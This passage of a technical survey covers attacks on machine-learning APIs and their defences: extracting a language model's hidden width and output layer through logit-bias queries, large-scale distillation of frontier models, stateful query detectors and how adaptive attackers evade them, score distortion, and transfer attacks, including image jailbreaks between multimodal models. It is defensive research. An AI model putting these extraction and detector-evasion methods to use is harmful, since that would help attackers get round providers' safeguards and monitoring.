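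In a real model, rounding errors mean that no column is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop to the size of rounding errors. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with each query until it reached about 2,048. The estimated width was off by at most one for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which the method gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

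The same logits also reveal W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. For instance, doubling every weight in W and halving every hidden number leaves the logits unchanged, so an attacker can't know which version the provider uses.

### From five scores to the whole list

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias between -100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers could use this to restrict the model to certain words, but it also let an attacker push any token into the top five.

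A log-probability is the token's logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that answer. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels this number:

zᵢ − z_R = (yᵢ − y_R) − B

Here y is a log-probability, R is a reference token, and B is the bias added to token i. Suppose B is 10 and the API returns −0.007 for token i and −5.007 for the reference. The difference is 5, and subtracting the bias gives −5, so the token's original logit was 5 below the reference. (The paper prints B with the wrong sign.)

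Each query reveals four tokens' logits relative to the reference. Finding a width of 2,048 takes slightly more than 2,048 prompts, with slightly more than 2,048 logits for each, or about a million queries.

In this simple version of the attack, about 512 queries in a row contain the same text and differ only in their bias settings. A detector that compared only the text would classify them as exact duplicates. If it exempted exact duplicates, which is reasonable for images, it would miss the whole attack, so the query store would have to include each request's settings.

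### What the attack recovered in 2024

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five of its models that were available in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
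| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights typically differed from the real ones by less than 0.001, after allowing for the unknown mixing.

The attack recovers one layer. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to the others, and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. The layer alone isn't enough to compute the gradient of the output with respect to the prompt, because that gradient also depends on all the other layers.

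Withholding log-probabilities increases the number of queries the attack requires but doesn't stop it. An attacker who can still set a bias can find out how much must be added to a token before the model outputs it. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five log-probabilities.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack, to block it or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested changes include removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden words, and refusing requests that use both a bias and log-probabilities. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt.

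Another suggestion is to limit the number of biased queries for each prompt, which would be a simple stateful detector. To hide a width of 2,000, the provider would allow at most 400 of these queries, because each can reveal up to five logits. The limit can't depend on the model's real width, or it would reveal that width. The provider would also have to pool queries from all accounts, since an attacker could otherwise split them among several accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that this puts customers' privacy at risk.

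### Restrictions on reasoning in 2026

Anthropic's newest restrictions protect the reasoning a model writes while working out its answer. This text is valuable for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese report on the company's defences, describes a test with Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on its full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Returning only summaries therefore makes the copy worse, but still capable.

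The API returns the reasoning in "thinking blocks", which a developer's program sends back as the conversation continues. Anthropic says distillers commonly edit the text around these blocks as part of extraction. The API now returns an error if a block comes back with instructions, tools or messages that differ from those that produced it. According to Anthropic's help page, the check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to new accounts on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. 许 gives the cutoff for new accounts as August 31, 2026.

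This check doesn't need a similarity threshold or a record of other customers' queries. But it also affects honest developers who edit earlier messages, for instance to remove old search results from a long conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers developers ways to adapt.

### Reports of large-scale distillation

Distillation is a form of model extraction, but its queries differ from those used for gradient estimation. A distiller collects many good answers to varied tasks and uses their text as training data, while an attacker who estimates sensitivity looks for the small difference between the answers to two almost identical prompts. Reports of distillation therefore don't show how often anyone tries gradient-style probing on language models.

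OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that distillers had targeted them, according to Lawfare. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot AI (more than 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (more than 150,000).

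Accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which an active customer could easily reach. Anthropic instead looked for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also used IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

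Anthropic also looks at the prompts themselves. Its warning signs are very high volume in a few subjects, repetitive structure, and content that would be useful for training a model. In its example, a user prompts the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic considers tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts to be suspicious.

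Resellers make distillation harder to detect. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. That would weaken the signal for a detector that tests traffic in batches.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory accusing Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the companies Anthropic had named. The agencies tell providers to compare each customer's usage with what is normal for the subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. CyberInsider lists further signals from the advisory, including round-the-clock automated activity and shared accounts that connect from several IP addresses. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also point to accounts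 with similar registration and payment details, and to thousands or even millions of queries on a single topic.

The agencies and Anthropic both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object that these companies used it on a huge scale, in breach of the providers' terms.

In the advisory, the agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

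### The error rates providers publish

Anthropic's February post gives no error rates for its detectors. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. This figure is hard to check from outside, because Anthropic can only count data taken by distillers it has recognised, so a distiller who learned to look like an ordinary customer would drop out of the count.

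Anthropic's classifier for blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a reported false positive rate below 0.1%. The report doesn't specify whether this is a share of requests, conversations or accounts. If the rate were 0.1% of requests and errors were independent, an agent that made 500 requests during a task would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block. The figure covers only this classifier, not the methods Anthropic uses to link accounts.

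### Customers who look like distillers

Most of the signals in these reports also occur in legitimate traffic.

| Signal | Named by | Legitimate traffic that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment details and coordinated timing | Anthropic and the agencies | A company whose employees have separate accounts |
| Repeated prompt structure | Anthropic | An application that puts the same instructions in every request |
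| Thousands of queries on one topic | Anthropic and the agencies | A medical or legal benchmark |
| A new account that immediately reaches its limit | The agencies | An evaluator who tests a model on its release day |
| Automated activity around the clock | The agencies | A monitoring tool or a coding agent |

SecureWorld says such signals could misclassify benchmarking and large business customers. An evaluator might send 10,000 mathematics problems with the same instructions and ask for step-by-step reasoning. A distiller could send the same requests and differ only in how it used the answers.

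Safety testers' queries can resemble those of an attacker estimating sensitivity. To find out whether a model's refusals depend on wording, a tester changes one word at a time and compares the responses. Testers who measure bias do the same with names, for example by sending a job application under 100 different names to see whether the model's rating changes. If the API returns log-probabilities, testers may record those too.

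Agents are a different problem because they usually resend the whole conversation at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 words of instructions and files and adds 200 words per step. Its fiftieth request contains 14,800 words, about 99% of which also appeared in the forty-ninth. Each request also depends on the model's last answer. For image queries, this dependence can help distinguish an attacker from a security camera, but agents show it in normal use.

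### Similarity measures and shared templates

Comparing the full text of requests works badly when they all contain the same long template. Suppose a customer-service application sends 2,000 words of instructions followed by a 40-word question. A detector that compares 20-word windows, like the one in Blacklight's text trial, would match about 98% of the windows in any two requests, even if the questions had nothing in common.

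A distiller might use a 60-word template followed by a 40-word task. About 51% of the windows would then match, so the honest application would look much more suspicious than the distiller. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, has the same weakness. At most 2% of the application's words would differ between requests, compared with up to 40% of the distiller's.

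Embeddings don't necessarily solve this problem. Many small encoders process only the first few hundred tokens of a text, which would all come from the application's template, so every request would get the same embedding. A detector that counts similar pairs, as SEAT does, would then count all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 requests as similar.

The batch detector of Liu, Guo and Dong could also raise false alarms on prompts built from a template. Suppose the average similarity is 0.95 within a batch from one harmless application, 0.3 within past traffic and 0.25 between the two. The squared discrepancy is then 0.95 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is large.

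Liu, Guo and Dong report a false positive rate of 0.3% per window, but their benign traffic never included a new customer with an unfamiliar template. For each test, they used 80% of a collection of normal queries as past traffic and drew the benign windows from the remaining 20%. Attacks that used templates or a specialised subject were easier to detect than others. The templates may have contributed to this, and an honest customer's template could also cause their traffic to be flagged. Liu, Guo and Dong also warn that comparing raw wording can miss attacks, because a distiller's templates may read like ordinary requests.

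A provider could remove the text that an account repeats in every request and compare only what is left. The customer-service application would leave varied questions, while an attacker who swaps single tokens would leave a long series of isolated words, which is much easier to notice. But a distiller would leave varied tasks that look much like the application's questions, and a bias tester would leave a list of names that looks as unusual as the attacker's isolated words.

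## Responding to a detection and what the response reveals

If a provider responds to a detected attack in a way the attacker can see, such as closing the account or refusing a query, the attacker learns that something in the recent queries triggered the detector. The response that best stops the current attack may therefore help the attacker avoid detection next time.

### The main responses

Chen and colleagues close the attacker's account, either immediately or after a delay. Li and colleagues' Blacklight rejects each flagged query. *AdvQDet* returns the stored answer to a similar earlier query. A provider could also return altered answers or ask a person to investigate.

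| Response | Cost of a false alarm to the customer | What a persistent attacker loses | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at once | The account | The price of a new account | That a recent query triggered the detector |
| Ban after a delay | The account, unless the provider finds the mistake first | The price of a new account, minus some extra answers | Roughly when the detector reacted |
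| Reject the query | One answer | One answer | Whether the detector flagged each query |
| Return an earlier answer | Possibly a wrong answer, without warning | One answer | Little, if the copy is hard to notice |
| Return an altered answer | A wrong answer, without warning | Time spent on misleading answers | Possibly something about the model |
| Refer to a person | Some privacy | Nothing until the person acts | Nothing until the person acts |

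*AdvQDet* recommends repeating the answer given to the earlier, similar query because this gives the attacker no new information and doesn't harm honest users. The first claim is mostly right, since an attacker who compares two nearly identical images would get the same answer for both and measure a slope of zero. The second is true only if similar images should get the same answer. For example, if the detector treats a security camera's stills as matches, the service might keep returning "empty room" after a burglar has walked in.

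An attacker with score access would probably notice the copied answer, because two different images rarely get exactly the same probabilities. With label-only access the copy is much harder to spot, since neighbouring images usually have the same label anyway.

Li and colleagues point out that altering answers would require more computation and record-keeping, and that the provider would have to avoid giving the attacker a valid answer by accident. *AdvQDet* warns that altered answers may still leak information about the gradient.

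Lee and colleagues mention forensic investigation and reports to the authorities as possible follow-ups. A human reviewer could quickly clear the owner of a security camera, but couldn't check the 300,000 false alarms a day in the earlier Facebook example. An investigator also needs evidence, even with a forensic system such as *SEA*. Fingerprints and encodings don't show what the images looked like, so the provider would have to keep the images, which would reduce customers' privacy somewhat.

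### Why Blacklight rejects queries

Li and colleagues chose to reject flagged queries rather than ban accounts because a ban is hard on honest customers and easy for a well-funded attacker to overcome. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries would lose about one answer to rejection. If the first flag triggered a ban, the same customer would have a 63% chance of losing the account, as calculated earlier.

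Rejection works only if the detector flags most of the attack's queries. Suppose an attack needs N answers and the detector flags a share C of its queries at random. The attacker then has to send about

N / (1 − C)

queries. An attack that needs 322 answers would take 328 queries at the 2019 detector's coverage of 1.8%, about 10,700 at 97%, and 64,400 at 99.5%.

Blacklight did better than this formula predicts. HopSkipJump needed about 1,205 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence, and Blacklight flagged 97.1% of the attack's queries. The formula predicts that the attack would need about 41,600 queries against Blacklight, but none of the 1,000 runs succeeded within the limit of 100,000. This is probably because Blacklight rejects queries that resemble earlier ones, rather than rejecting at random, and the attack depends on comparing similar queries. Another detector that flagged the same share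 of queries could do much worse if it missed the ones that mattered most to the attack.

### What it costs to avoid a ban

Chen and colleagues estimated what an attacker with only one account would have to spend to evade their 2019 detector. They generously assumed that the attacker knew in advance which queries would trigger it. Their best attack, NES with a learned disguise, needed 13,400 queries on average and would normally trigger 97 detections.

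If the provider stores each query for 100 hours, the attacker can wait for the store to empty before each of the 97 detections. Producing one adversarial example this way takes 97 × 100 = 9,700 hours, or about 404 days.

If the provider instead stores each customer's last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to replace them with unrelated ones 97 times, which takes about 970,000 queries. At Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, those would cost $1,455, which Chen and colleagues round to $1,500. Without the detector, the attack's 13,400 queries would cost about $20. Storing 10,000 encodings would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per customer per month.

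If the 24% of attempts that failed cost as much as the successful ones, an adversarial example would cost about $1,900 on average.

An attacker who can open more accounts saves money by doing so if each one costs less than $15, the cost of replacing the stored queries once. At $5 each, 97 accounts would cost $485.

The estimates are also much lower for newer attacks. The next table applies the same method to two of the attacks that Feng and colleagues ran against this detector in 2023. Its detection counts are the maximum the detector's design allows.

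| Attack | Queries | Detections to avoid | Wait with a 100-hour store | Cost with a 10,000-query store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, learned disguise | 13,400 | 97 | 404 days | $1,455 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,063 | 20 | 83 days | $300 |
| SurFree | 146 | 2 | 8 days | $30 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues made a similar estimate for QPA, their graph-based detector, which clears its records every 24 hours. Their attacks needed 6,721 queries on average, and QPA detected them after about 20. An attacker sending 20 queries a day would need 333 days. But Liu and colleagues' short attack, with a median of 39 queries, would take two days at that rate.

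### How much an attacker learns from a ban

An attacker can't use the API to directly measure the similarity that the 2019 detector's secret encoder assigns to two images. The attacker can only see whether and when the provider closes an account. Chen and colleagues measured how many bits of information this reveals, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

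Checking whether one image resembles 50 others takes 51 queries and reveals at most one bit. With the best choice of queries, an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits per account, using about 68 queries. Building a surrogate of the encoder usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, so Chen and colleagues expect that an attacker would need thousands of accounts.

A provider that wants to reveal even less can delay the ban, for example until the flagged account's number of queries reaches the next power of two. An account flagged at its 70th query would stay open until its 128th. If no customer sends more than about a million queries, a ban can happen at only 21 points, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. However, the attacker may get up to twice as many answers from each account and need only half as many accounts.

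In a second version, the first possible ban comes at 50 queries and each later one comes after 10% more queries than the last. The account flagged at its 70th query would then close at about its 73rd. The attacker gets at most 10% more answers per account, so the disguised NES attack would still need about 97 / 1.1 = 88 accounts. The timing of each ban reveals at most 6.7 bits.

An immediate ban leaks 5.6 bits to an attacker who wants to learn as much as possible per query, but an attacker who cared only about the number of accounts might learn more from each one. If an immediate ban could come at any of a million queries, its timing could reveal up to 20 bits. This delay reduces that limit to 6.7 bits.

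Compared with banning accounts, rejecting flagged queries, as Blacklight does, gives the attacker fewer answers from the model but can reveal much more about the detector. The attacker sees whether the detector flagged each query and can keep using the same account, so 1,000 queries could reveal up to 1,000 bits. At Chen and colleagues' rate for immediate bans, 1,000 queries would reveal about 82 bits and use up about 15 accounts.

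### Tests with attackers who use the responses

*AdvQDet* and Li, Zhang and colleagues report later evaluations in which adaptive attackers raised their success rates against several detectors from near zero to near 100% in many tests. The table shows average success rates for the first two evaluations and the results of the two attacks that Lee and colleagues ran.

| Evaluation | 2019 detector | Blacklight | PIHA | The evaluation's own detector |
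|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvQDet*, 2024 | 86% (CIFAR-10 only) | 87% | 86% | 0% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | not tested | 78% | 88% | 4% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026, CIFAR-10 | not tested | 0% and 0% | not tested | 0% and 0% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026, ImageNet | not tested | 35% and 55% | not tested | 0% and 0% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who disguised their queries but didn't use the detector's responses. These attackers succeeded only about 8% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA, far less often than attackers who used the responses. The two kinds of attack differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that seeing the responses helped attackers a great deal. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the older detectors' failures partly to decisions that leak the detection threshold.

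The newer detectors did far better, although the evidence for them varies in strength. *AdvQDet* stopped all six adaptive attacks on both image collections and detected them after about three queries on average. *AdvQDet* also tested attackers who knew the underlying encoder or every detail of the detector. Similarity scores fell only slightly, and even attackers with full knowledge triggered the detector within five queries.

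QPA's average of 4% includes two weak results on CIFAR-10, where the Square Attack succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18%. QPA did worse against these attacks because they sometimes finish before it has enough queries to examine.

The test of the 2026 detector is the least convincing. Lee and colleagues used 20 images from each collection and tested only the phase that looks for similar queries. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. They stopped each attack after 50,000 queries, although the same attacks needed 20,000 to 35,000 without a defence. Blacklight stopped every attack in their CIFAR-10 test, but the same two attacks succeeded against Blacklight at least 82% of the time in the other two evaluations. Lee and colleagues' attacks were therefore probably weaker, so a 0% success rate is less evidence that a detector works.

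In all three papers, the developers of the new detector ran the test. Blacklight had also done well against adaptive attackers in its own developers' tests.

A provider should assume that attackers can use any visible response to learn about the detection threshold. It could make its responses less visible by delaying bans or returning earlier answers, but honest customers would then find it harder to notice when they had been flagged by mistake. For example, a customer can complain about a refused query or try it again, but may believe an outdated label.

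### Altering the scores for everyone

A provider can avoid this problem by altering the scores it returns to every customer, without trying to detect attackers. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) proposes a method that changes the scores but never the label. There is no detection threshold for an attacker to discover and there are no false alarms, but every customer receives less accurate scores.

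Many score-based attacks track the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label. The label changes when the margin falls below zero, so the attacker makes small changes to the image and keeps those that reduce the margin. Dashed Line Defense makes the reported margin an unreliable measure of the true one.

The defence divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ. Let b be the start of the interval that contains the true margin, and r the distance from b to the true margin. The reported margin is then one of two values:

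high value = b + hτ + (1 − h) · r

low value = b + hτ − h · r

In the main tests, τ is 6 and h is 0.3. Each interval contains 50 narrow bands that alternate between the high and low values. The defence changes only the highest score to produce the chosen margin.

Suppose an attacker is making steady progress and the true margin falls from 8.94 to 8.58. These margins all lie in the interval from 6 to 12, so b is 6.

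| True margin | r | Value used | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.94 | 2.94 | high | 9.86 |
| 8.82 | 2.82 | low | 6.95 |
| 8.70 | 2.70 | high | 9.69 |
| 8.58 | 2.58 | low | 7.03 |

The first step looks very successful because the reported margin drops from 9.86 to 6.95. But every further improvement within the interval is reported as more than 6.95, so the attack discards it. The attacker is stuck unless a single change takes the true margin below 6.

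Fu and colleagues prove that this kind of trap is very hard to escape under certain assumptions. For a version that chooses randomly between the two values, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

where p is the chance of getting the high value and ε limits how much the true margin can change in one step. With p at 0.5, τ at 6 and ε at 0.5, the limit is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%, even with unlimited queries. The proof also assumes that the original image has a margin of at least τ.

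In the experiments, ordinary attacks succeeded on 9% to 28% of photographs, so the assumptions often failed. Some photographs probably started with smaller margins, and some changes to the image probably moved the margin by more than the proof allows.

### Results of Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers, each on 1,000 photographs it had classified correctly. The Square Attack could send up to 2,500 queries per photograph and change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range. They also tested three adaptive versions of the attack. The table shows the share of photographs that the classifiers still labelled correctly, first under the ordinary attack and then under whichever of the four versions did the most damage.

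| Classifier | No defence | AAA, standard | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% / 1.6% | 52.4% / 36.8% | 73.4% / 22.2% | 72.3% / 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% / 3.1% | 61.7% / 41.5% | 79.9% / 17.5% | 76.4% / 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% / 15.1% | 70.5% / 56.3% | 91.9% / 40.6% | 91.0% / 81.4% |

AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), an earlier defence from 2022, also alters the reported margin. Its developers replaced the linear version after reviewers pointed out a weakness. Fu and colleagues found that the new version was still vulnerable to adaptive attackers, although its developers had presented it as robust to them. On RegNet-Y, an adaptive attack reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with the newer version and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear one.

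They also tested a defence that adds random noise to every image before classification. At the stronger of two noise levels, its worst results were 8 to 13 percentage points below those of Dashed Line Defense. The noise also changed the label of 2.5% to 4.3% of the original photographs, while Dashed Line Defense changed none.

The worst results for Dashed Line Defense came from an adaptive version of the attack that searches more slowly and is weak even against an undefended model. Without any defence, it left WideResNet-50 with an accuracy of 58.1%, only 2.8 points lower than with the defence. Dashed Line Defense therefore seems to force attackers into a slower search without doing much to stop that search. With more than 2,500 queries, attackers might do considerably more damage.

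### What altered scores cost honest customers

The reported margin can differ from the true one by up to τ. A larger τ gives stronger protection but distorts the scores more, so Fu and colleagues recommend a large value only when customers don't need exact scores.

With τ at 6, the distortion can be severe. Suppose the scores are logits, only two classes matter, and the API converts the logits into probabilities with softmax. A true margin of 5.5 corresponds to a probability of 99.6% for the model's answer, but the API reports a margin of 0.15, which corresponds to 54%. A true margin of 1 corresponds to 73%, but the API reports 2.5, which corresponds to 92%. A hospital that sent every answer below 80% to a doctor would check the first case and skip the second.

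A service whose customers don't need scores could return only labels. Dashed Line Defense has no effect on label-only attacks because it doesn't move the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues' short attack needs only labels, so altering scores wouldn't slow it down.

Altering scores can still complement detection on services that must return them. If the distortion forces an attacker to send more queries, a stateful detector has more chances to detect the attack. Fu and colleagues did not test this combination.

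## Attacks prepared offline and transferred

Stateful detection and altered scores interfere with an attacker's search on the target model. A transfer attack avoids both because the attacker searches on a surrogate model and may send the target only the finished image. Chen and colleagues write that their 2019 detector "by definition" can't detect such an attack, and Li and colleagues list transfer attacks as one of Blacklight's two limitations.

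A stateful detector has nothing to compare a single query with, and even a few attempts at the same photograph could go unnoticed. Suppose an attacker uses two surrogates to prepare two versions of a photograph, each with every pixel value shifted up or down by 8 brightness levels. If the directions are unrelated, half of the values differ by 16 levels between versions. At Blacklight's usual settings, only about 2% of the 20-value windows would stay the same, far too few for a match.

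A provider could also inspect each image individually, but Tramèr's 2021 argument suggests that a reliable detector of this kind is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier.

### Where the surrogate comes from

How much a provider can see before the finished image arrives depends on how the attacker obtained the surrogate.

| Source of the surrogate | Queries to the target during preparation | What the provider could notice |
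|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target's answers | Hundreds to millions | The copying stage |
| Trained on public data | None | Nothing |
| Downloaded open-weight model | None | Nothing |
| Any surrogate, combined with queries | Often fewer than without one | Similar queries |

Monitoring batches of traffic may reveal the copying stage, but this helps only if the provider reacts before the attacker has enough answers to build a surrogate. After that, the attacker can keep using the surrogate and submit finished images from a new account.

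Downloading an open-weight model to use as a surrogate requires neither the labelled examples nor the skill needed to train one on public data. The surrogate may also be closely related to the target if the provider built its service on an open model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested text attacks on 16 models that accept both text and images. Success rates on models not used to prepare the attack ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher when the target contained the same language model as the surrogate.

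### Why adversarial examples transfer

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that models trained separately for the same task have decision boundaries that lie close together, which suggests that their weaknesses are related.

In one test on handwritten digits, images were on average 1.64 from the surrogate's boundary in the direction of the attack, and the gap between that boundary and the target's was only 0.32. An attacker who moves an image by slightly more than 1.64 + 0.32 = 1.96 will therefore usually cross both. When the target had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, but the attack moved images by 5 and still went past both boundaries. That limit is generous, equivalent to a typical change of about 18% of the range in each of a digit's 784 pixels.

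An attack can also work in many directions. For one pair of simple networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions at right angles to one another that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the averages were only 15 and 2.

This leaves open why separately trained models end up with similar boundaries. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the training data. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

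average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image.

Suppose a faint texture averages +0.3 in pictures of cats and −0.3 in pictures of dogs, and an invisible change to the pixels can shift it by 0.5. The texture helps a classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can turn a cat's +0.3 into −0.2. Ear shape might average +0.8 in cats and shift by only 0.1, so it would be robust. Training rewards a model for using both features. If two models rely on the texture, the same change misleads both.

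To test this, the researchers gave each CIFAR-10 class a fixed wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled a cat, for example. They slightly altered each training image until a standard classifier also gave it that wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered images and wrong labels. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. The new classifier still got 43.7% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. What people see in the pictures would have taught it to call dogs cats, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images.

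Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues also trained five network designs on images altered in this way. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images. Five designs is a small sample, but the result matches the theory's prediction.

A newer explanation, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), starts from how networks store features. A network often represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. This overlapping storage is called superposition.

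Suppose a layer has two numbers and stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). The network measures the first feature by multiplying the layer's numbers by (1, 0) and adding the results, so raising the second feature by 1 also raises the first feature's reading by 0.6. This interference can add up, so an attacker can cause a wrong answer by making small changes to many seemingly unrelated features.

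In small artificial networks, attacks transferred more often when the networks had arranged their features more similarly. The share that transferred was 5% when the features in the training data were unrelated, 33% when they occurred in pairs, and 98% when stronger correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. When a network had enough room to keep all its features at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

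The evidence from realistic models is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random starting points develop similar interference patterns, and that attacks on them tend to follow those patterns. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only possible cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that superposition and robustness affect each other in toy models, but had no way to control superposition in real models. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the formula for the best attack doesn't by itself prove that superposition causes the weakness.

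These explanations are compatible, since patterns in the data could shape both the features and the boundaries. They suggest that a provider gains little by keeping a model's design secret if attackers can train on similar data.

### When transfer fails

Attacks don't always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a version of the digit collection on which adversarial examples did not transfer between two simple types of model, although both were vulnerable to direct attacks. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) identify the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main factors in transfer.

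*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found that an attack may transfer well from one model to another but not in reverse. A provider that tests its model against a single surrogate could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

Two groups of researchers reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks, pictures that get a model to give answers its developer tried to prevent, did not transfer between models that accept text and images. Gupta and colleagues explain this failure by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal numbers.

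Suppose two networks always give the same answers, but one stores its internal numbers in a rotated form. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. A change to the internal numbers of one network, applied unrotated to the other, usually has almost no effect. For a random rotation of H internal numbers, the typical effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

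√(2 / πH)

With 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues argue that in many of these models an image works more like a change to the internal numbers, because a separate encoder converts the image before the language model receives it. Consistent with this, they transferred image jailbreaks between models with similar enough internal representations.

### Surrogates that save queries

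Hybrid attacks do part of the work on a surrogate model and the rest on the target. Chen and colleagues tested one in 2019 that trained its surrogate on the target's labels for random variations of a single image, so the surrogate only had to imitate the target near that image. The variations were spaced widely to avoid detection. The attack succeeded 14% of the time and triggered 82 detections over 8,192 queries, about half the maximum of 160 that the detector's design allows for that many queries.

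Chen and colleagues gave the attacker the best spacing in advance, which a real attacker would have to discover. The attack failed when it had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, because the variations rarely included enough examples of that label.

A surrogate can also supply a good starting point for an ordinary query-based attack. Li and colleagues tested two of these hybrid attacks on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the hybrids needed 1,473 and 1,240 queries on average, while NES without a surrogate needed about 12,600. Blacklight detected all 100 runs of each hybrid, after two queries on average, and flagged about 99% of their queries.

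Hybrid attacks therefore remain detectable as long as they search near one image. But a better surrogate leaves less searching to do, and if the starting point already fools the target, the hybrid is a transfer attack that uses one query.

### Transfer tests from 2019

Chen and colleagues proposed combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training. This method computes adversarial examples on several other models and adds them to the training data, so that the target learns to classify them correctly.

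To test it, they prepared attacks on a surrogate that differed in design from the target but was trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. Each attack could change any pixel value by up to 5% of its range. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Classifier | Error on clean images | Single-step attack, any wrong label | Carlini–Wagner attack, any wrong label | Carlini–Wagner attack, chosen label |
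|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues transferred more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which takes many small steps. An attack that is stronger on the surrogate therefore isn't necessarily stronger on the target.

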